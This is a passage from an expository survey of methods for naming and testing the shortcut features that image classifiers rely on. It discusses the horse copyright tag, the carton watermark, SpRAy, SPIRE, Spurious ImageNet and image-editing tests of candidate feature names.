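The describer may also mention things usually associated with a class. For a photograph of a bee eater, the retrieved phrases included "distinctive chirping sound", which no photograph can show. In an example from Sammani and Deligiannis, a classifier labelled a leatherback turtle "volcano", and the generated explanation mentions fire, lava flows and a bright red glow. The glow is a plausible cue that could be tested by changing the colour, but one would expect a language model to mention fire and lava when describing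 any volcano. Their method keeps the sentence with the highest CLIP similarity to the image, which again favours sentences that describe the picture well.

Captions can also misname the feature. On ImageNet photographs with artificial frost, bias-to-text produced the keyword "window", because the frosted pictures look like photographs taken through a window. A developer who responded by collecting more photographs of windows would not address the frost. *ViG-Bias* (2024) uses heat maps to focus the captioning model on the regions that influence the classifier. This may keep the caption from describing an irrelevant object, but the caption could still misname what is in the region.

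Using several describers only partly helps. When Kim and colleagues used five captioning models, all five produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", and only one produced "rainforest". Models that learned from similar web data may share associations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers. An investigator can also withhold the predicted class from the describer and include images the classifier gets right, to see whether the same words come up.

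### Scoring a label with generated images

The CoSy test by Kopf and colleagues checks a unit's label using images that an image generator makes from that label. It runs these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, records the unit's average activation for each image, and compares the activations for the two sets.

The main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A useless label scores about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. A second score, the mean activation difference, is how far the average activation for the generated pictures exceeds the average for the controls, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

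Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output units, where the class name is the correct label. The correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers then tested labels for 50 randomly chosen units near the end of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
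|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels often did little better than chance. Many were vague, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and are hard to turn into images, so their low scores may partly reflect the limits of the image generator. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method that also uses the CoSy benchmark, may have an advantage too because it generates images of candidate concepts much as CoSy does. In ResNet-18, scores for all the methods were generally lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simpler patterns that are harder to describe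 in words.

A label can pass this test and still be the wrong name. Suppose a unit responds to fur. Pictures generated from "dog" contain fur and most control photographs don't, so "dog" gets a high AUC. For a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, the label "cat" would probably pass. The label "water" might pass for all four water units that Augustin and colleagues found, if the generated pictures were varied enough.

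CoSy also measures only the unit's activation. A unit can respond to sand every time while the final layer gives it almost no weight in the logit for "fiddler crab", so even a perfect label for the unit doesn't establish that the classifier relies on sand.

Comparing rival names, as with the fiddler crab, would test the label itself more strictly. An investigator could test the fur unit on pictures of fur coats and hairless dogs. If "dog" is the right label, the hairless dogs should activate the unit more than the coats do.

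## Source tags and watermarks found with heat maps and then tested

In two well-known cases, heat maps highlighted a copyright tag on photographs of horses and a Chinese watermark on photographs of cardboard cartons. Researchers then edited images to test whether the writing affected the predictions.

### Passing a score back to the pixels

The horse tag came to light through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for making heat maps. LRP starts with the score that a classifier gives a class and divides it among the units of the last layer. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. If unit i contributes an amount z_ij to the input of unit j (its activation times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

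R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and the fraction is unit i's share of the total input to j. Under this rule, the pixel relevances add up to the original score.

As an example, take a network with two pixels of value 1 and 2, two hidden units and one output score:

| Hidden unit | Input from pixel 1 | Input from pixel 2 | Activation | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
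| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The score is 10, so A gets a relevance of 6 and B gets 4. Pixel 1 supplied a third of A's input and half of B's, so its relevance is 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/2 = 4. Pixel 2 gets the remaining 6, so it appears brighter on the heat map.

In this small network, setting pixel 2 to zero would lower the score by exactly 6. In a real network, contributions can be negative and units can switch off, so a region's relevance doesn't generally equal the drop in score from removing it. LRP only divides up a score that the classifier has already produced, so measuring the effect of removing a region still requires editing the image and running the classifier again.

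The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the shares become very large. One remedy is to add a constant to the denominator. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found that this gave the best heat maps for one type of classifier, even though the relevances no longer added up to the score. They judged the maps by altering the highest-ranked parts of an image first and measuring how quickly the score fell.

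### The horse tag

Bach and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes the edges in many small patches of a greyscale image, summarises these descriptions for different parts of the image, and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier.

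The deep network's mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above other pictures, was 72.1%, compared with 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier. For horses, however, the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. The heat maps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on a copyright tag. Its relevance lay mostly in the bottom left corner, where the tag was, while the deep network's lay on the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the benchmark.

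When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, while the rest of the heat map stayed the same. The deep network's prediction hardly changed, so the classifier's failure was probably not due to the edit spoiling the picture.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, also tested whether the tag was sufficient for a "horse" prediction. They placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier did not predict "horse" until they added the tag to the picture.

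Together, the two edits are good evidence that the tag affects the output. They are weaker evidence of how often it determines a prediction, because they show its effect on individual pictures. An average heat map over a sample of horse images also highlighted the corner, so the effect wasn't confined to one photograph. But roughly four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier must have ranked many of them highly for other reasons.

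The meadow also complicates the result, because grass probably appears in many horse pictures. The tag might produce "horse" only when there is also grass. Adding the tag to a car on a city street would test this.

The edits also don't show which property of the tag matters, because cutting it out removes the letters, their sharp edges and a mark in a particular corner together. The classifier works on a greyscale copy, so colour can't be the cue, but position might be, because the classifier keeps separate summaries for different parts of the frame. An investigator could test these possibilities by moving the tag to the opposite corner or replacing it with other lettering of the same size.

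### Sorting heat maps into strategies

Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them into groups:

1. A program makes a heat map for each image of interest and shrinks all the maps to the same size.
2. It applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
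3. The calculation yields a series of numbers called eigenvalues. A large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues suggests that the groups are clearly separate.
4. A person inspects the groups and describes what each has in common.

SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format pictures. Removing every tag would therefore not stop the classifier from using hurdles.

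The tag probably formed two groups because it ends up in different positions when portrait and landscape heat maps are resized to the same shape. SpRAy compares the pattern of relevance across the frame, so it can split a single cue into two groups. It could also put two different cues in the same group if they appeared in the same corner.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the edge pixels. Aeroplane pictures usually have sky at the edge, which made the padding a smooth blue band, and for one group of these pictures the relevance lay on the band. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

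Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small datasets in which the shortcut almost always matched the class. Many methods for correcting a shortcut need labels that mark which images contain it, and Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels. They then compared corrections based on SpRAy's labels with corrections based on the true ones. They report that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or the groups are severely imbalanced.

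Both weaknesses are consistent with how the method works. A handful of exceptions may be too few to form a group, and a cue such as object size has no fixed place on a heat map. Delzer and Bender still know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

### The carton watermark

Many of ImageNet's training pictures for the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a person to contact there. Heat maps in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed that ResNet-50, a widely used network, focused on the watermark when it predicted "carton". None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures across all classes.

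To test the cue, Li and colleagues added the Chinese word for "shortcut" to every validation picture, repeated three times across the middle in half-transparent white characters. If the network used this watermark as evidence for cartons, accuracy should rise on real cartons and fall on other classes. The table shows the changes in percentage points for three of the tested models and the average across all of them. ViT-L/16 is a transformer trained only on ImageNet.

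| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy on cartons | Average probability of "carton", all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| Average | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

The rise in accuracy on cartons is the clearest evidence, because a watermark that only obscured the image should have made cartons harder to recognise. The individual figures are rough, though, because the validation set has 50 pictures per class, so CLIP's 12-point rise amounts to six pictures. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a large collection of web images that other researchers have used to train versions of CLIP.

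ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56, so much of the loss probably had other causes. For example, the characters cover part of the object, and they may raise the scores of other classes.

### What exactly is the cue?

"Chinese watermark" combines several possible cues: the meaning of the words, the shapes of the characters, their position and their transparency. Li and colleagues varied the text on ResNet-50, with these results in percentage points:

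| Text of the watermark | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | −6.12 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.66 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.39 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| Arabic text | −7.79 | +4 |

The meaning of the text can't explain these results. None of the texts refers to cartons, and the same word raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points in Chinese but by 8 in English. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark, rather than its content, causes the effect. That is true of the text's meaning, but its appearance clearly matters. If Arabic text has almost no effect on cartons and Korean text works nearly as well as Chinese, the feature is narrower than "watermark" but broader than "Chinese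 characters".

The researchers suggest that the effect is stronger for characters with complex shapes, like those in the training pictures. The result for Chinese numbers, which have simple shapes, fits this idea. But the texts also differ in length and in how much of the picture they cover. Testing invented characters with the same number of strokes could show whether the network responds only to real Chinese writing or to any dense, square shapes.

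In the table, the Japanese text reduced overall accuracy less than the Arabic text did, but it raised accuracy on cartons much more. Ranking the two watermarks by overall accuracy alone would therefore put them in the wrong order as cues for "carton".

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, provide better evidence about position and script. They placed random strings of seven common Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits at random positions on 998 ImageNet pictures. They then used the AUC, as in the CoSy test, to measure how well each class score in 20 networks separated the watermarked pictures from the originals.

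The class scores most sensitive to Chinese characters separated the pictures much better than the scores most sensitive to the other three kinds of text. The strings were random, so their meaning again can't explain the result. The characters also don't have to be in the middle to affect the scores, though they may have more effect there. Neither Li and colleagues nor Bykov and colleagues compared different degrees of transparency, so these experiments don't show what effect solid characters would have.

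Bykov and colleagues also found that, besides "carton", the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were sensitive to Chinese characters. In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were. Some other scores reliably fell when the characters appeared. The classes most sensitive to other kinds of text included "web site" and "book jacket", whose pictures naturally contain writing, so that sensitivity need not be a shortcut. A high AUC doesn't mean that the predicted class changes, because another class may still have the highest score.

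### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A developer who has confirmed that a network uses a named shortcut will usually try to train the network not to use it. Li and colleagues found that this can increase the network's reliance on a different cue. They call the problem Whac-A-Mole, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images that the researchers built for this purpose. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training set, the background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of images. The researchers used group DRO, a form of worst-group training that needs labels to define the groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when one cue didn't match the car.

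| Cues labelled during training | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Second object | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 |

With labels for the background alone, the network relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Labels for both reduced reliance on both cues, but a developer working with real data may not know that the second cue exists. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

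On ImageNet, the effect was smaller. After Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, the model lost 64.0 points of accuracy on such pictures, down from 69.4. But the watermark now raised carton accuracy by 36 points, up from 30. That difference is only three pictures, so it would be weak evidence by itself. It may have arisen because altering the textures leaves the watermark visible and can even make it stand out more.

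The researchers reduced the model's reliance on several shortcuts at once with a method that trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1 points for a misleading background and 2.7 for a misleading object. This method needs no labels for individual images, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut to edit.

Whac-A-Mole also affects how a named cue should be tested, because a new network trained on data without the cue may reach the same accuracy with another shortcut. High accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original network ignored the watermark. Editing test images shows what the original network uses.

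### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

The tag and the watermark are both visible marks that a person can recognise once a heat map points to them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artificial cues to the training images, which gave them models that verifiably relied on those cues, and tested three kinds of explanation:

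- feature attribution, which includes heat maps
- concept activation, as in the TCAV scores for coloured bars
- training point ranking, which lists the training images most relevant to a prediction

All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes suggested that a model depended on a spurious cue when it did not. A suspicious bright patch on a heat map is therefore only a reason to run an editing test, and a model may still use a shortcut even if its map shows no such patch.

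*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on the same scale, again for cues unknown in advance. It is more optimistic, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective.

Detecting a cue is easier than describing it. Suppose a classifier has learned to use a blurred background, and the heat map correctly highlights the grass behind a dog. A viewer would probably name the cue "grass". Replacing the blurred grass with a sharp street might seem to confirm the name, because the prediction would change. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to sharpen the grass or replace it with an equally blurred street.

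## Editing images to test the name

Cutting out the horse tag and stamping characters onto cartons were edits designed for one cue each. The same approach works for most named attributes if the investigator follows these steps:

1. Write down the proposed name and its rivals, with the result that each one predicts.
2. Choose images that have the attribute and images that lack it, without looking at the classifier's predictions for them.
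3. Edit in both directions, removing the attribute where it is present and adding it where it is absent.
4. Check every edited image before running the classifier on it. The attribute should have changed, and nothing else should have.
5. Make control edits, which are similar in size and kind but leave the attribute alone.
6. Run the classifier on the originals, the edited images and the controls. The name gains support only if the edits change the output clearly more than the controls do.
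7. Repeat the test with a different way of editing.

Removing the named feature from images tests whether it is necessary for the model's prediction, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Investigators have to check the edits before they see the classifier's output, because otherwise they may find fault only with the edits that gave an unwelcome result.

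The ways of editing differ in cost, in how natural the results look, and in how they go wrong.

### Covering part of the picture

The easiest edit is to mask the region containing the attribute, for example with a grey patch, which requires only an outline of the region. But Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a mask that follows an object's edge leaves the object's silhouette visible. A rectangular mask hides the shape but can also cover much of the surrounding scene.

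Masking also can't separate two descriptions of the same pixels, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern". Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture". To tell these apart, an investigator has to change one property and keep the other, for example by giving the snake smooth skin or putting scales on a garden hose.

Some cues, such as a racket being above a person's head, have no region of their own to mask. Masking the racket or the person destroys the relation but also removes an object, so moving the racket down to the person's side would be a better test. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore argue that scoring explanations by masking favours cues that are easy to mask.

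Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the region with plausible content based on the surroundings. The result usually looks more natural than a grey patch, but it may contain seams or overly smooth textures that affect the vision model even if a viewer doesn't notice them. The generative model may also restore the cue, for example by filling a hole in a snowfield with more snow.

A control edit can show whether such traces affect the score. The investigator inpaints a region of the same size elsewhere in the image. If the score changes just as much, the original result is weak evidence that the model uses the attribute. A stricter control is to cut the object out, inpaint the gap, and paste the object back in the same place. The object is unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the seam or from any inpainted pixels that remain.

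### Removing and adding whole objects

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, applied masking systematically. Their method, SPIRE, uses the COCO photographs, in which annotators have outlined every object of certain kinds. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network to identify which objects a photograph contains. To test whether it used people to detect tennis rackets, they took photographs that contained both and covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the racket visible. The network's prediction about the racket changed in 63% of these photographs.

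They ran the same test on all of the roughly 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. In 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Across all the pairs, the average was 10.0% and the median 7.7%. These figures are a rough control because they show how often covering some other object with a grey box changes an answer. A general sensitivity to grey boxes is therefore unlikely to explain the 63%.

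The control is imperfect because the average includes small objects, while a tennis player may fill much of the frame. The method also never covers the racket, so covering the player with a box can leave the racket surrounded by grey. A closer control would put a box of the same size over the court or the crowd, and would also surround a racket with grey in photographs where nobody is holding it.

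Unedited photographs support the same conclusion. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without them. This comparison avoids the artificial grey boxes of the edited images, but the two kinds of photograph probably differ in other ways, such as how large the racket appears. The edited images keep the same racket in the same scene. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

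Plumb and colleagues also show one photograph edited in two ways. The network no longer detected the racket when they removed the person, but it still reported one when they removed only the racket. The heat map for this photograph would have misled a viewer, because it suggested that the person didn't matter.

SPIRE counts a change of answer in either direction. For the pair "tie" and "cat", the network had learned that a cat means there is no tie, so removing a cat can make it report a tie. An investigator should therefore record the direction of each change, because "uses cats to detect ties" would be the wrong description.

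The results also show why a correlation in the data can't replace the test. People appear in 54% of the training photographs with toothbrushes and in 54% of all training photographs, so a person's presence barely helps predict a toothbrush. Yet "toothbrush" and "person" were among the 29 pairs. In a separate experiment, the researchers built training sets for 13 pairs of objects and varied how often the two objects appeared together. For five pairs, the network's accuracy on balanced data barely fell even when the two objects nearly always appeared together in training.

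Even 63% doesn't establish that "person" is the right name, because hiding a player also hides the sports clothes, the raised arm and the hand on the grip. Replacing the player with someone in an office suit, in the same pose, would test whether the clothing matters, and replacing the player with someone sitting on a bench would test whether the pose does.

Plumb and colleagues add an object to an image by copying its pixels from another photograph into the same position, without covering the main object. The pasted object can end up floating in the air or be the wrong size. A suitable control is an unrelated object of similar size, pasted in the same place. If a pasted suitcase makes the model predict "tennis racket" as often as a pasted person does, the strange placement is probably the cause.

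Both kinds of edit require knowing where the object is. For a set of skin lesion photographs, some with brightly coloured stickers beside the lesions, no annotations of the stickers' locations existed. The researchers wrote a program that groups image segments by colour, then marked by hand which of nine groups were stickers. This method found 86.7% of the sticker material, and 99.0% of what it marked as sticker was correct. If part of a sticker is left in the image during a removal test, the classifier's answer may stay the same, and the test will then underestimate how much the classifier relies on stickers.

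Testing with edited images can be less reliable when the model was also trained on them. SPIRE also corrects shortcuts by retraining on images with objects added or removed, and a network can learn to handle the grey boxes used in such edits while still relying on the shortcut. Plumb and colleagues therefore excluded tests that used the same kind of edit as the training.

### Photographs that show only the cue

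Testing with real photographs avoids traces of editing. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that showed a suspected cue but no object of the class, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make the model predict the class by itself.

To find candidates, they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a wrong prediction. For each class k, they multiplied every feature in the network's last layer by its weight for that class. These products add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then found the directions in which the products varied most across the training photographs of the class. This splits the logit into separate contributions:

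f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l for image x. A person looked at the photographs with the largest values of α_l, a synthetic image that maximised it, and heat maps, then judged whether the direction represented something other than the class object. Reviewing all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in about 230 classes.

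For 100 of these features, the researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. They ranked the nine million photographs in the OpenImages collection by α_l and chose 75 for each feature. Two people had to agree that each chosen photograph contained the cue but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class for it.

That last condition makes counting wrong predictions partly circular, since the photographs were included because classifiers got them wrong. The main score is therefore an AUC, as in the CoSy test. For each class, it measures how well the classifier's score for that class separates ImageNet validation photographs of the class from photographs showing only the cue. A classifier that doesn't depend on the cue should reach 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

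| Network | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |

ImageNet-21k is larger than ImageNet-1k and has many more classes, including some that are cues in ImageNet-1k, such as bird feeders and flags. Training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a flag from a flagpole. The selection of photographs also affects the comparison, because the robust ResNet-50 supplied the ranking and was one of the four classifiers used as a filter, which may partly explain its low score.

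A network can have a high AUC and still be misled by the cue. For "quill", the cue is handwritten text. The ConvNeXt-L network with the larger training set had an AUC of 0.93 for this class, yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". It was merely more confident when a quill was present. For "puck", it labelled all 75 photographs "puck", although none contained one. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network had never learned the object, because the puck is tiny or invisible in the training photographs, while the ice hockey players and the edge of the rink are easy to see.

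The researchers also ran a small test without the circularity. For three classes, they collected ten photographs of the cue alone, using neither α_l nor any model's predictions to choose them. These are the results for the robust ResNet-50:

| Class | What the photographs show | Labelled as the class | Average probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 0.57 |
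| Gondola | Buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 0.61 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

With 1,000 classes, these rates are far above chance, but they are imprecise. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to almost 90%. The rates also describe only the robust network, so those for ordinary networks could be quite different.

In collected photographs, other things change along with the attribute. A photograph of a feeder usually also shows a garden, and there is no matching photograph of the same garden without the feeder. If the attribute is something a person can move, an investigator can take the missing photograph. With the camera on a tripod, two pictures taken a minute apart will differ in little except the feeder and its shadow. A third picture, with a lantern hanging in the feeder's place, provides the control. This method is slow, and it doesn't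 work for things an investigator can't move, such as snow or canals.

### Editing by written instruction

Many recent image editors accept an instruction such as "remove the bird feeder" and produce the new version with a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. Users don't have to draw outlines, and they can also change attributes that have no outline, such as the weather, the light or the material of an object.

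The generator may change more than the instruction mentions. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) list shifts in colour, distorted shapes and new spurious attributes among the off-target changes seen in counterfactual images in general. Many methods try to prevent such changes by penalising the total difference between the original and the edited image. According to Qiao and colleagues, this works for the image as a whole but often leaves local errors. A small average difference per pixel therefore does not prove that only the named attribute changed.

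Subtracting the original image from the edited one shows where the pixels differ. If the feeder is gone but the flower bed has changed too, the investigator can paste the original flower bed back. For an attribute that affects the whole frame, such as the light, people have to check the edit. They can view the original and edited images in random order, without knowing which is which, and mark whether each attribute on a list is present. The list should include the rival names, because an edit that removes the red flowers along with the feeder can't show which of the two the model uses.

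The same check reveals failed edits. Suppose an investigator asks an image editor to remove the feeder from 100 photographs labelled "hummingbird", and the prediction changes in 40. If the checkers find that the feeder is still there in 20 photographs, and the prediction stayed the same in all of those, the rate among successful edits is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Without the check, the investigator could mistake failed edits for evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on feeders. The investigator should report both the 40% and the 50%, since the photographs in which the editor fails may be unusual in other ways.

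An editor can also produce false support for a name, because it may add objects that usually appear with the requested one. If it is asked to add a feeder, it may add a hummingbird too, and the classifier would then be correct to answer "hummingbird". A useful control is an instruction that leaves the named attribute alone, such as "make the fence taller", because it shows how much the classifier's output changes when the editor merely regenerates the scene.

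### Letting the classifier guide the edit

All these methods need a name to start with. Another approach begins with the classifier and asks for the smallest change that would alter its prediction. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a photograph x₀ and look for the image x that solves

maximise log p(k | x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

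Here p(k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to a target class k, d is a measure of distance between images, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A program follows the classifier's gradient step by step, as in feature visualization, but keeps the result within ε.

Delzer and Bender explain that comparing the original image with the edited one can uncover features that the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier meant to recognise smiling faces might be trained on portraits in which a watermark often accompanies a smile. Starting from a serious face with a faint watermark, the program strengthens the watermark and leaves the mouth unchanged, and the prediction changes to "smiling". This would show that a stronger watermark is sufficient to change the prediction for that face, but not that the classifier ignores mouths. The program may have changed the watermark only because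 darkening a few letters uses less of the allowed distance than reshaping a mouth. To test whether the mouth also affects the prediction, an investigator would have to edit it and keep the watermark fixed.

The main danger is that the same calculation produces adversarial examples. When Boreiko and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50, the network became highly confident in the target class although the picture showed no meaningful change. A new prediction without a visible change that can be named is a sign of this failure. Even if a change is visible, the investigator should reproduce it by ordinary means, such as pasting in a watermark from another photograph. If the pasted watermark has no effect, an invisible pattern in the guided image probably caused the new prediction.

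Networks trained to resist adversarial examples behave better. In the examples that Boreiko and colleagues show, such networks reached high confidence only after the picture had acquired recognisable features of the target class. But a robust network is a different classifier. In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 correctly classified 57.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. A name that comes from the robust network is therefore only a hypothesis about the ordinary one, so Neuhaus and colleagues also ran their photographs of cues through other networks.

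The measure of distance also affects what changes. Boreiko and colleagues compared three measures from the same family, in which the differences between pixels are raised to a power p before they are added up. With p = 2, the changes spread over the whole picture, including the background. With p = 1, they were concentrated in a few pixels, often with unnatural colours. The researchers preferred p = 1.5, which mostly changed the object. They asked 18 machine learning researchers to judge images for 94 target cases:

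| Judgement | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Even the best setting produced images that looked realistic in well under half of the judgements. The choice of p also makes the results harder to interpret. A changed background under p = 2 may result from the distance measure, while a setting that concentrates the changes on the object could hide a real background cue. Boreiko and colleagues still used the method to detect a watermark cue for the class "granny smith", a variety of apple.

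Some newer methods deliberately avoid changing spurious features. Qiao and colleagues train a separate model to split the classifier's features into causal and spurious ones, and then penalise changes to the spurious part. They argue that changing a traffic sign's shape to turn "stop" into "go" is less informative than changing what is on the sign. This approach makes sense for explaining what would have to be different in the world, but it doesn't suit testing a named shortcut, because it suppresses the change that the investigator wants to see.

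Neuhaus and colleagues guide a diffusion model to increase one spurious contribution α_l and the probability of the class, while keeping the picture close to the original. For "freight car", this added graffiti but no part of a freight car, and the robust network changed its prediction. That change is unsurprising because the method directly raises the class probability. The fact that graffiti was enough to cause it is more informative. Pasting ordinary graffiti from another photograph onto a wall would test the name independently.

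### Bird feeder or red flowers?

A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and part of one appears in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues show ten photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, which they selected because four networks all predicted "hummingbird". The robust network's confidence ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The networks predicted "hummingbird" even for photographs with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

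The obvious name, "bird feeder", is too narrow on this evidence, because many of the OpenImages photographs that passed the same filter showed red flowers and no feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues, who describe their labels as coarse, point out that hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers. OpenImages contains few such feeders, so they added feeder photographs from Flickr. The photographs don't show whether the networks respond to feeders themselves, to red flower shapes anywhere, or to the gardens where both are found.

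Suppose an investigator starts with photographs of a red feeder in a garden, with no bird, that a network labels "hummingbird". Each name predicts a different pattern for the probability of "hummingbird" after four edits:

| Edit | "Bird feeder" | "Red flower shapes" | "Garden background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the feeder grey | High | Low | High |
| Replace the feeder with red flowers | Low | High | High |
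| Move the feeder in front of a white wall | High | High | Low |
| Remove the feeder and fill the gap with leaves | Low | Low | High |

Removing the feeder can't distinguish "bird feeder" from "red flower shapes", but recolouring it can. The control is to recolour a similar area of something else, such as a red fence panel. If the investigator pastes the feeder against a white wall, the control is to cut it out and paste it back into its own garden, which leaves the same seam without changing the background. The wall should not be so bright that it changes the feeder's exposure.

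The starting photographs all lack a bird, so they test only whether the cue is sufficient. The investigator should also remove feeders from photographs of hummingbirds. If the network still predicts "hummingbird", it can recognise the bird without the feeder, and the feeder mainly causes false alarms. Adding a feeder to photographs of bees would show how often the cue changes the prediction to "hummingbird", without relying on pictures chosen because networks misclassify them.

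If the grey feeder lowers the probability and the red flowers keep it high, "red flower shapes" fits better than "bird feeder", but it still combines a colour and a form. Testing a plain red ball and a white flower of the same size would separate the two. If neither keeps the probability high, the network probably needs both colour and form. If the grey feeder and the red flowers both keep the probability high while the leaves lower it, the network may have learned two cues.

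## Measuring how strongly a classifier relies on the named attribute

After editing and checking the images, an investigator runs the classifier on each pair and summarizes the several hundred pairs of outputs as a measure of reliance. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same named attributes differently.

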